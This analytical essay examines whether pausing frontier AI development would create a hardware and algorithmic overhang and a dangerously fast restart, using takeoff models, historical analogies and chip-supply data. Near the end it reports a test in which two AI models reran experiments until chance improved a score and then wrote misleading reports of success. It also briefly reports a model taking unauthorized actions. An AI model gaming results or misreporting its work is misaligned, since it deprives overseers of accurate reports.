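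Davidson then uses an estimate, which he attributes to the AI Futures Project, that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, two tenfold increases by 2033 would make it 25 times as fast, and four by 2040 would make it 625 times as fast, which he rounds to 600. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

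Gan's exponent of 0.5 implies a weaker effect, a factor of about 3.2 for each tenfold increase rather than 5, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.7. The gap between the two assumptions widens with each further tenfold increase.

| | 2033 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (2030 = 1) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Speed-up at 5 per tenfold | 25 | 625 |
| A year then takes | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Speed-up at 3.2 per tenfold | 10 | 100 |
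| A year then takes | 37 days | 3.7 days |

Davidson's factor is not extreme, since Kwa's guesses correspond to factors from 3.3 to 7.6. Even with the lower factor of 3.2, a collapse in 2033 would leave the world with weeks instead of a year.

Dividing a year by the speed-up may somewhat overstate how much a pause shortens the takeoff, because compute would also have grown during the original year. Gan's model includes this growth. After a 60-month pause, the laboratory does research 32 times as fast, but its takeoff shortens only by a factor of about 19, because compute hardly grows during a takeoff that lasts about a month. If we raise the exponent to 0.7 and keep the original takeoff at 18 months, the takeoff after the pause lasts about ten days.

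The estimate of less than a day deserves much less confidence than the estimate for 2033, because it applies the same factor across four tenfold increases, with no allowance for diminishing returns or for the time it takes to train and test new models. But a much slower restart could still be dangerous, since most governments would be unable to respond to an acceleration that lasted only a month.

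Unused algorithms could make the restart even faster. As Davidson describes the plan, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and the international body in charge, the Consortium, decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could use all the banned algorithms almost immediately, which would raise capabilities before the extra compute had produced any new research.

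### More projects and a greater temptation to defect

During a long pause, more companies and countries would acquire enough compute for a dangerously fast takeoff. In Gan's model, 60 months into the pause, a project with a thousandth of the leading laboratory's compute has as much as the leader had at the start. If it also had an Automated Coder and its compute kept growing, it could complete the takeoff in about 18 months. A project with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about eight months. For a similar reason, Belrose expected enforcement to become harder as training hardware became cheaper and smaller.

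Plan A also spreads compute more evenly among countries. Davidson reports that before the agreement the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's compute, China 8 per cent and the rest of the world 12 per cent. In 2040 the shares are 35, 20 and 45 per cent. Total compute would by then be 10,000 times as large, so China would have about 2,500 times as much as the United States had before the agreement. Since companies must publish their algorithms, China would nearly catch up in software too. Davidson worries that this would put China in a much stronger position if the agreement broke down and a race began.

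The same build-up would make the agreement less stable. A government considering breaking it must judge whether it could finish a secret project before others noticed and responded. They would have far fewer chances to detect a project that took a week than one that took 18 months. Davidson thinks a single project could reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to overcome any opposition. Governments that feared this from a rival would be tempted to act first. Bostrom lists the same problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to cheat even though all would do better if nobody did.

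A cheater would need to divert only a small share of its compute. At Davidson's factor of 5, a project with one per cent of the 2040 stock would still have a hundred times the total of 2030, enough to compress a year into about two weeks. At Gan's factor of 3.2, the same year would take about 37 days. Inspectors would therefore have to notice that a small part of the world's chips had been diverted, and governments would have to act within days or weeks. Plan A is meant to deter cheating by allowing countries to destroy one another's data centres, but Davidson doubts that they would do it quickly enough, or at all.

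### The danger without a pause

The comparison so far assumes that takeoff would be fairly gradual without a pause, which Belrose considered the default in 2023. But another commenter on *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* pointed out that AI companies could have an overhang even without a pause. If powerful AI comes very soon, companies will still have room to scale up their compute, and they could use that room to make the new systems stronger.

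Software improvements alone might also make AI progress very fast. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model what happens once AI can replace all human researchers at an AI company, if the company's compute stays constant. They estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress then happens in less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years of progress happens in that time. They stress that their inputs involve a good deal of guesswork, but the results suggest that avoiding a pause would not guarantee a gradual takeoff.

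This reply is strong for a short pause. The speedup from a 12-month pause in Gan's scenario is no larger than the disagreement among the AI Futures Model's forecasters about how fast takeoff would be without a pause. The reply is much weaker for a five-year pause with full growth in compute, because a one-month takeoff would be far faster than any of their median forecasts.

The added speed also matters less the more likely a catastrophe already is. Davidson concedes that if an intelligence explosion is 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction anyway, making it a hundred times as fast can hardly make things worse. The risk could rise by at most one percentage point. In the AI Futures Project's own example, a full-speed takeoff has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, so extra speed could add up to 25 points. People who want a long pause because they consider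 disaster nearly certain therefore have the least reason to worry about overhang. Davidson remains sympathetic to Plan A, partly because more compute could let developers build AI systems whose reasoning is easier to inspect.

He worries most about a world in which a lack of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent. A pause that let chips accumulate could remove the shortage and allow a fast takeoff that would otherwise never have happened. The idea has a precedent in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, where pausing improvements in software efficiency affects the speed of the takeoff in much the same way as increasing investment. A world without an intelligence explosion is also plausible. Davidson and Houlden put the probability at about 40 per cent that software progress does not keep accelerating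 after AI takes over the research, although their median estimate is that progress would initially be eight times as fast as in 2020 to 2024.

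## The view that there would be little catch-up

Some writers expect that catch-up would not shorten the delay much or make the restart abrupt, because catch-up seems rare in the history of technology and AI companies need much more than chips.

### A search for overhang in other technologies

In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for anything like a hardware overhang in the history of other technologies and found none. His essay, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, considers technologies that depend heavily on an input that can improve separately, as cars depend on engines. To count as an example, a technology had to stop progressing for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, while its input kept improving, and then progress faster after the interruption than before it.

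Heninger looked at several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries, mostly on cost and production, and from 21 case studies by AI Impacts. He searched for graphs that showed a clear trend, a pause and a rapid return to the trend, and checked what had caused each pause. He also considered products that governments had banned and later legalised.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. A new record followed in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, came close to Heninger's trend line through the records of 1920 to 1940, and stalled again. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, so the input had improved while progress on the record was stopped.

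Even this case is a poor analogy for an AI pause. The war ended 18 years before the burst, and private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. Car builders therefore spent much of the pause waiting for engines, whereas AI companies might have their new chips at hand on the day a pause ended. Record attempts also had small budgets, tens of millions of dollars at most. Heninger suspects that someone would have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more.

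Other candidates failed for different reasons. The capacity of optical cables stopped growing and then caught up with its trend, but the pause was technical, because the next generation of cables needed three design changes at once. Particle accelerators advanced in bursts as physicists invented new designs. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but Heninger could not find costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which gives no sign of a sudden fall in cost, but this is weak evidence because habits and incomes had also changed.

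Heninger also points to American nuclear plants, which were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s until stricter safety rules raised their cost. People who want looser rules hope costs could fall about tenfold, back to their 1960s level. A full return to the old trend would make plants a million times cheaper, which nobody expects. He admits the trend would probably not have lasted anyway. The example is a fair warning against extending trend lines, but it concerns what people expect from a repeal that has not happened.

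Heninger's "No" shows that rapid catch-up is rare among technologies in general. It is weaker evidence of how often catch-up follows the right kind of pause, because he does not report how many technologies had one. Many of his graphs contain pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but he does not classify all of these pauses by cause. One reader thought examples of catch-up were missing mainly because the right kind of pause hardly ever happens.

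Readers proposed another candidate, the navies of the great powers between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 nearly stopped battleship construction. After the treaty system broke down in 1936, the United States built warships on an enormous scale. One reader calculated that the American aircraft carrier fleet grew about eightfold during the Second World War, giving small carriers less weight. Aircraft had improved greatly in the meantime, which made carriers far more useful.

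Heninger found that figures for total tonnage seemed to show an overhang in the US Navy and perhaps the Italian navy, but not in any other great power's. He then decided that the figures were unreliable, partly because they mixed warships with auxiliary ships. In any case, the size of a navy mostly reflects how much a country chooses to spend on it, and a country at war with Japan would have built many carriers with or without an earlier treaty. Such a buildup is an increase in effort rather than catch-up. But if an international crisis ended an AI pause, governments might increase their effort in the same way, and AI development could restart quickly even with few extra chips.

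### Whether AI is different

On the AI Impacts site, a reader objected that many technologies develop no overhang because they are limited by research into the technology itself. AI might instead be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. In Gan's model, the exponent on the input would then be near zero for most technologies and well above zero for AI. The land speed record supports this objection. A car's top speed depends heavily on engine power, and this was the only case in which Heninger found a burst of progress after an outside interruption.

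But jet engines also improved regardless of what happened to record-breaking cars, which make up almost none of the jet engine market. AI is a major market for graphics processors and, Heninger notes, the only one for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. A pause in AI would therefore slow the improvement of chips, its main input, whereas the war interrupted the record attempts while speeding up engine development.

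A legal pause might also end less completely than a war. Heninger argues that governments rarely lift a ban completely, because the coalition that won it still exists and now defends the status quo. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar the following year, strict guidelines replaced the halt, and the field is still more regulated than it was before the halt. Similar restrictions would slow an AI restart. Belrose fears a sudden restart because she makes the opposite judgment, that foreign competition would force governments to drop the rules.

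Heninger adds that a ban would deflate the excitement that a young industry depends on. Investors could return quickly once the ban ended, but experienced staff who had moved to other fields would be harder to win back. Despite his "No", he considers an overhang plausible and worth worrying about. He thinks it more likely, though, that AI progress would resume at a similar or slower rate, if the ban ended at all.

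### Several inputs that depend on the same demand

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay from August 2023, makes a broader version of Heninger's point about demand. It argues that a pause would reduce AI companies' demand for hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, including tools for very large training runs and a concentration of skilled people working on the same problem. Chipmakers would expand production less, funders would pay for less research, and fewer people would enter the field. The author would be much less surprised by a sharp jump after a pause that held back only one input. Some of the work also has to happen in order, so companies might need nearly as long to use up an overhang as they would have needed to make the same progress without a pause.

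In Gan's model, moderate losses add up. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with full growth in compute, delays the final level by 5.2 months. We calculated the effects below for a case where the laboratory also loses experienced staff and good tools, so that it gets less research from the same chips for the rest of the takeoff.

| What the pause reduces | Residual delay at the final level (months) | Recovered share |
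|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.2 | 56% |
| Research per chip, by a quarter | 7.8 | 35% |
| Compute growth during the pause, by half | 8.4 | 30% |
| Both of these | 11.3 | 5% |
| Research per chip, by half | 12.0 | 0% |

Two losses can together remove nearly all of the catch-up, even if each alone would leave a good deal of it. If research per chip fell by more than half, the final level would arrive more than a year late, so the delay would be longer than the pause itself. Even a loss of a quarter would be large for a one-year pause, though, because a company that kept selling its existing models could keep many of its engineers.

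Losses of people and tools are more plausible after a five-year pause, but they matter less if compute has kept growing. In Gan's model, the laboratory then has about a thousand times as much compute as at the start, and halving its research per chip would lengthen the takeoff only from 1.0 to 1.9 months. A shortage of people and tools is therefore not enough to rule out a dangerous jump after a long pause unless the growth of compute also falls sharply.

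The essay's main evidence that a pause would slow chipmakers' expansion is the chip shortage of 2023. Manufacturers had expanded cautiously even during a boom, so the author expected them to be even more cautious if their largest customers suddenly wanted less. A commenter drew the opposite conclusion and gave estimates for a three-year pause. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would release three new generations, each four times as good as the last at running models, so the same money would buy 64 times as much compute. The commenter argued that algorithms have historically improved faster than hardware, so they would add at least another factor of 64, for a total of 4,096. If the largest developers were also willing to double their spending on a single training run each year, the total would reach about 32,000.

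These assumptions are generous. Nvidia's top gaming cards, the commenter's example, have come out about two years apart, and at that pace the chips would improve by a factor of 8 in three years, not 64. At the slower rate Belrose used, the factor would be 2.3. The spending forecast also assumes much of what the two were arguing about, since the author asked whether laboratories would keep raising their budgets if a pause lasted ten years.

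The commenter's trends amount to 32-fold growth a year with or without a pause, so a pause would not create the whole increase. It would change how much of that growth reached the frontier at once.

The commenters were more convincing when they questioned whether demand would fall so far. Nvidia also sells chips for video games, and customers would want more computing power to run existing AI models. Another commenter expected existing commitments to sustain hardware research for a few years, and doubted that people would avoid the field unless they expected a long pause. A third thought the essay's reasoning would hold if the pause stopped nearly all AI research, but that about 90 per cent of the overhang problem would remain if it stopped only the largest training runs. This distinction seems the best way to settle the exchange, and it makes the essay's argument strongest for broad, long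 pauses and weak for a simple cap on training runs.

### What each training run teaches

Even companies that kept all their staff and chips through a pause would miss some of the lessons that come from larger training runs. A much larger run needs more machines to work together, and they can fail in ways that engineers have not met before. Developers also choose the settings for a large run partly from experience with smaller ones. In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman adds that some algorithmic improvements become possible or worthwhile only at larger scales, so researchers could not find or test all of them during a pause.

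Working models also help developers by bringing in revenue, attracting researchers and investors, speeding up research and showing how people use AI. AI Impacts describes these as feedback loops in which progress leads to more progress. Frightening new capabilities could slow progress by provoking restrictions, but Stein-Perlman thinks the loops speed it up on balance. A pause would interrupt them, which makes a full return to the old curve less likely.

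He does not know how much a developer's training run benefits from an earlier one a tenth of the size. The effect on catch-up would depend on the length of the pause. In Gan's scenario compute takes about 20 months to grow tenfold, so a 12-month pause skips less than one tenfold step and a 60-month pause skips three. Suppose, for illustration, that each skipped step required an extra three-month training run before other progress could continue. The 12-month pause would then delay the final level by at most 8.2 months instead of 5.2. After the 60-month pause, the takeoff would last ten months instead of one. That would still be fast, but governments and safety researchers could do far more with the extra nine months.

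Three months is only a guess, and AI systems that had already automated coding might need less. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* provides a related estimate. It models how software progress accelerates once AI does all the research, and suggests that retraining time slows this acceleration only slightly. Software must double about six times before the pace of progress doubles, compared with about five times if retraining time is ignored. The estimate relies on assumed parameters, and it covers the time spent on training but not the lessons lost when developers skip a step.

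Measuring those lessons directly would require comparing two developers that had the same chips and methods but differed in whether they had done the smaller runs. A new company that starts with a very large run is close to the developer that skipped them, but it can hire people and copy techniques from rivals that did the smaller runs. After an industry-wide pause, no rival would have done them.

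The partial pauses of 2026 were too small to show whether catch-up happens. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for several weeks. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in its own reinforcement learning. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by about 5 per cent in two weeks, so any catch-up would be very hard to detect.

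### The nuclear test moratorium

The pause in nuclear weapons testing is a larger example. In the autumn of 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives these numbers of tests.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
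|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

At its average pace of 1957 and 1958, the Soviet Union would have carried out 100 tests from 1959 to 1962. It carried out 138, all in the last 16 months of that period, so by this count it more than made up for the tests it had missed. The United States would have carried out 218 but carried out only 106. It had missed nearly 150 by the time it resumed testing, and had made up only about a quarter of them by the end of 1962. Both recoveries would look larger if the baseline were 1957 alone, since 1958 was an unusually busy year.

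The two countries had used the moratorium differently. Time's *The Atom* reported that most military experts and scientists thought the Soviet Union must have spent at least a year preparing. In *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, Ogle (1985), a physicist who had helped to run the American tests, wrote that the United States had dismantled most of its testing facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. By the end of 1959, much of its organisation for overseas tests had disappeared.

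During the nuclear test moratorium, American weapons laboratories continued to design bombs and study how to detect secret tests. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves, 2020) describes eight underground safety experiments at Los Alamos in January and February 1960. Such experiments release very little nuclear energy, typically less than the energy of the conventional explosives that set them off. The series revealed safety problems in existing weapons and led to repairs. The moratorium thus resembled an AI pause that stops the largest training runs but permits small experiments.

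Related projects also gave test specialists a reason to stay. One was Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as excavation. In the epilogue to Ogle's book, four of his colleagues credit such projects with making the quick return to underground testing possible. Atmospheric testing had no similar projects to keep people and equipment together, and resuming it took months longer and was much harder.

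The number of tests does not measure how much knowledge the laboratories had recovered. Most of the weapons tested in the Pacific in 1962 worked very well, but underground tests in the following years exposed faults in several weapons, including some that designers had approved during the moratorium without a full test. The four colleagues conclude that a large part of the American stockpile would have been in serious trouble by the mid-1960s if testing had not resumed. They had spent their careers in weapons testing and opposed a lasting ban, so they had reason to stress the damage. But the faults support Stein-Perlman's point that calculation and small experiments cannot replace every large experiment.

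Governments kept funding nuclear laboratories throughout the testing moratorium because they still wanted the weapons, so there was no equivalent of the fall in private demand that Heninger expects for AI. A nuclear test is also more like a training run than a gain in capability, and a burst of tests need not bring an equal burst of progress. The comparison therefore works best for an AI pause between rival governments that keep funding chips and laboratories, and much less well for a pause that leaves private companies without a reason to invest.

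Rivalry also made the moratorium fragile. According to the National Security Archive (2003), pressure for testing on both sides ended it. Steeves recounts that the Soviet Union's surprise return to testing then made American military leaders insist on staying ready to resume. When the two countries agreed in 1963 to ban all but underground tests, the United States promised to keep the ability to return quickly to atmospheric testing. For some years the Air Force maintained special aircraft and rehearsed with laboratory staff. But as a return came to look less likely, money went to other programmes and experienced people gradually left. By 1975 the readiness programme had effectively expired.

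## Whether chips, algorithms and data keep improving during a pause

AI's inputs could decline during a pause, as American readiness for atmospheric nuclear tests did. But chips, algorithms and data depend on different buyers and kinds of work, so some would fare much better than others.

### Better chips and more chips

A developer's compute can grow because chips improve or because the developer uses more of them. Chips improve fairly slowly. They have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), close to the rate Belrose used. The installed stock grows much faster, and it tripled worldwide in 2025, mainly because buyers spent far more.

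This difference matters most for a long pause. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a developer kept its rental budget flat and rents fell in line with the cost of chips, it would have about 3.7 times its original compute after five years. OpenAI's compute has recently grown by slightly more than that factor in a single year. In Gan's model, the takeoff after such a pause would last 11.6 months, compared with one month if compute had kept doubling every six months.

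Compute can quadruple every year only if spending roughly triples every year, because better chips increase the compute each dollar buys by just 30 per cent a year. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If that spending roughly tripled every year, it would reach nearly $14 trillion a year after five years, more than a tenth of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to use most of the world's AI chips within a few years if they keep growing faster than the industry. After that, it argues, their compute could keep quadrupling every year only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

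A pause would make such an acceleration less likely, although existing models would still spread through the economy and an Automated Coder would be worth far more to customers than today's models. A continuation share of 1 over five years so looks like an upper limit rather than a forecast. The 10,000-fold growth in the Plan A scenario needs a similar explanation. At 30 per cent a year, better chips would provide a factor of about 14 in ten years, and the remaining factor of about 700 would have to come from many more chips or much faster improvement.

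### Who would still need the chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about as much on compute for research and training in 2025 as on compute for serving customers. Research and training had taken a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's figures show spending on them rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, so their share fell only because spending on serving customers grew faster.

The largest training runs use little of the research budget. Epoch AI found that final runs, which produce the released models, took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. At the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax they took 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. If OpenAI's proportion has held, a cap that stopped only its final runs would directly affect about 5 per cent of its total compute. Developers would have little immediate reason to rent fewer chips, so the continuation share would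 probably stay above 0.9. It could fall later if investors decided that the cap also limited future revenue.

A full pause would stop all frontier research. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading developers add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. If all five divided their compute as OpenAI did, frontier research used about a fifth of the world's working AI chips. The rest ran existing models, recommendation systems, smaller companies' projects and many other things that could continue during a frontier pause.

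But frontier developers would have a large surplus at first. A company that had been using half its chips for research could move them to serving customers, which would double its serving capacity without renting any more. If customers' use kept quadrupling every year, the surplus would last six months. After a year the company would need twice its original compute instead of four times, for a continuation share of 0.5. If use only doubled, because the models had stopped improving, the company would need no extra chips for a year.

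Recent demand makes the higher figure plausible for a short pause. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the price of renting AI chips has risen by about 30 per cent this year. However, much of the new demand was for coding and for agents that carry out long tasks, which recent models had made far more useful. During a pause, customers would keep finding uses for existing models, but demand probably would not keep growing that fast for several years.

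When the pause ended, a developer with enough money could also outbid the current users of chips outside the leading laboratories. Its compute could then jump even if the world's stock of chips had hardly grown. A developer could do the same without a pause, so this adds to the overhang only if the pause leaves developers with more money or other users with less need for chips.

### Why investment could fall

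Companies invest in data centres partly because they hope better models will bring in more revenue. In mid-2026, Deloitte cited projections that four major technology companies would spend up to $730 billion that year. According to Epoch AI, such spending already takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading construction. These companies would have limited room to keep increasing their spending if a pause made future revenue less certain.

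Returns on new data centres were uncertain even while training continued. Deloitte warned that rising server prices could weaken the case for building them, perhaps enough to slow or stall investment, although this had not yet happened. A long pause would weaken the case further.

Even a data centre under construction does not guarantee more compute. Deloitte estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, about 60 per cent of it for servers. An owner who lost confidence before ordering the servers could therefore still postpone more than half of the spending.

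The memory shortage has mixed effects on the overhang. Deloitte reported in mid-2026 that most memory chips cost at least four times as much as a year earlier, and that five leading server makers had more than $122 billion of current and expected orders for AI hardware. With so many buyers waiting, a modest fall in AI orders would shorten the queue before idling factories. But the shortage also slows the growth of compute even without a pause, which reduces the possible overhang. Some of the memory that AI companies stopped buying might also go into personal computers, whose sales Deloitte expects to fall as buyers put AI hardware first.

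### Chips already on order

Chips would keep arriving for months after demand fell. The scarcest components had lead times of four to 13 months in early 2026, according to Deloitte, and data centres need further weeks or months to install them. Dell, one of the largest makers of AI servers, sold $16.1 billion of them in its spring quarter and ended the quarter with $51.3 billion of unfilled orders. At that pace, it could have kept shipping for nearly ten months without a new order.

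We can use Dell's ten months as a rough guide to the whole industry. The table shows what happens to a world stock that usually triples every year, if chips keep improving by 30 per cent a year and none wear out. The continuation share is the average over the period.

| Spending after the pause begins | Stock after 1 year (start = 1) | Share | Stock after 5 years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as usual | 3.0 | 1 | 243 | 1 |
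| Stays flat | 2.3 | 0.74 | 12.4 | 0.46 |
| Existing orders arrive, then half the original spending | 2.0 | 0.65 | 7.1 | 0.36 |
| Existing orders arrive, then nothing | 1.9 | 0.59 | 1.9 | 0.12 |

In the first year of a pause, buyers' decisions make little difference to the stock of chips, because the chips already in the pipeline nearly double it even if nobody places another order. Over five years, the size of the stock depends almost entirely on whether companies keep buying.

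A share of about 0.6 to 0.75 therefore seems reasonable for a full one-year pause. In Gan's 12-month example, this raises the delay from 5.2 months to between 6.8 and 7.8. Mass cancellations could lower the share. Deloitte warns that order backlogs are vulnerable to cancellation, although buyers who have prepaid or signed long-term agreements would find it harder to withdraw.

For a five-year pause, a share between 0.1 and 0.5 is more likely than one near 1. Gan's laboratory would then need about 5 to 14 months to complete the takeoff after the restart, instead of one month. Five months would still be much shorter than the original 18 months. But the most extreme restarts require someone to keep increasing investment throughout the pause, as governments might if they expected the pause to end in a race.

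### The usual pace of better algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. The most widely used estimate, from the 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models*, is that the compute required falls by a factor of nearly three each year. Whitfill and colleagues put the factor at about 3.5, but their data fit anything from 2 to 37. The newest estimate, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), is that better algorithms made it 700 times cheaper between 2019 and 2026 to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. That is a factor of 2.5 a year.

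If such progress continued at full speed through a one-year pause, developers would resume with methods that got about two and a half times as much training out of the same chips. Whether it could continue depends on how much computing researchers need to find new methods, and on whether methods found on small machines also work on large ones.

### How much computing an invention needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first empirical attempt to measure how much computation it takes to develop algorithmic innovations. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. He chose these two leading open models because their developers had described their training in detail. For each innovation, he added up the computation used for all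 the models trained in the paper that introduced it, and noted how powerful the researchers' hardware was.

Developing a new algorithm often takes very little computation. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was first trained on one machine with eight graphics processors, in experiments that took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Barnett also lists byte-pair encoding, AdamW, RMSNorm and FlashAttention, which are all standard techniques in today's models. Developing these four and the transformer took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations in total. One possible rule that Barnett describes would allow each developer 10²¹ operations a month, enough to cover all five.

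Barnett asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under various caps on compute. Limiting researchers to either the computation that trained GPT-2 or eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips at once for testing. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

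However, among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the amount has risen about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the median would reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028, still 10 to 100 times less than a frontier training run used in 2025. If a pause capped the largest runs at their 2025 size, typical experiments would not reach the cap until about 2030 to 2033, and most of this research would be unaffected until then.

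These figures leave out much of the compute that the research used. Barnett counted only published experiments, so the figures exclude failed attempts, later work to check that an idea holds up in larger models, and the leading companies' secret methods. On the other hand, researchers with little compute might have used it more carefully or looked for different ideas.

Smaller AI companies provide some evidence that algorithms can keep improving when compute is limited. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers with a tenth of their rivals' compute try to keep up through efficiency, and DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But these companies could learn from larger rivals, which would be much harder during an industry-wide pause. Of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from outside the company.

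### Ideas that only pay off at scale

Barnett's count gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure each innovation's contribution. They removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and recorded how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most features reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. They also trained transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that it would need about 350 times as much.

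In their reconstruction, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 per cent of progress up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both save more computation in larger models. At a small, fixed scale, all the innovations together might have given only a 20-fold improvement, compared with about 3,400-fold at the frontier. On the same logarithmic scale, progress at the small scale would then have been a little over a third as fast as at the frontier.

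Small experiments can be misleading about large models. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a growing training budget between a larger model and more data. The rule gave too little to data, partly because they had derived it from small models, and later experiments corrected it. Researchers limited to small experiments during a pause might accumulate similar mistakes along with their discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues add that some valuable methods may even make small models worse, in which case nobody would pursue them until larger runs resumed.

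They conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, which seems to contradict Barnett, but the findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions. The transformer took little compute to invent but became far more valuable as training runs grew. A similar invention could appear during a pause and become valuable only afterwards, when developers applied it to all the chips they had gained. The algorithmic overhang would then be larger than small experiments had suggested, and the jump at the restart might be larger too.

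The evidence for this is limited. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more, so their results for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data on historical models and found that improvements of this kind had made almost no difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimates that a new method helps equally at every scale, but allows that the capability gain might grow substantially with the compute budget. The 700-fold saving at the level of GPT-2 also suggests that progress towards a fixed and fairly modest goal can be fast.

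### If experiments set the pace

Whitfill and colleagues take the opposite starting point from Barnett and assume that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute for experiments. With A for the efficiency of algorithms and E for experimental compute, their equation is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

More experiments speed up progress, but a positive β makes each proportional improvement harder to find than the last. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. In their model, this is why the length of tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to compute.

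Under OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. That forecast describes slower growth rather than a pause, but the equation also applies to pauses, and the result depends on what happens to experimental compute. If a rule stops only the largest runs and experimental compute keeps growing, algorithms improve at their usual rate. If experimental compute stays flat, algorithms keep improving, but more and more slowly. If companies must use every chip to serve customers, experimental compute (E) is zero and algorithms stop improving.

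Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of open models, each trained with similar methods but different amounts of compute. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, as the theory predicts. The test does not show that experiments are what limits the search for algorithms, which is the assumption that matters most for a pause. When they added human staff to the equation, halving the growth of compute still reduced the growth of task length by about 45 per cent. But that figure assumes that staff numbers keep growing, which an AI company might not be able to afford during a long pause.

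### Whether existing models could do the research

AI systems could supply some of the missing labour. A pause keeps them from becoming more capable, but it need not stop people from using them for research. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says its staff use GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, throughout the development of new models, from fixing training systems to running experiments.

Inventing new methods has proved harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI describe a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Each had to invent a training technique that would match one from a recent paper it had never seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training,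 and seems to have been copied from older methods. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote misleading reports of their success.

Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still fell short, so models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a separate experiment in which models tried to improve the training of a small language model. The models made progress, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

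Owen and Bye's test covers only one invention, and results in this area go out of date quickly. The test suggests that if a pause began with models like the ones they used, algorithmic progress would still depend heavily on human researchers. If a pause began at the Automated Coder stage, companies would have much more capable AI assistants.

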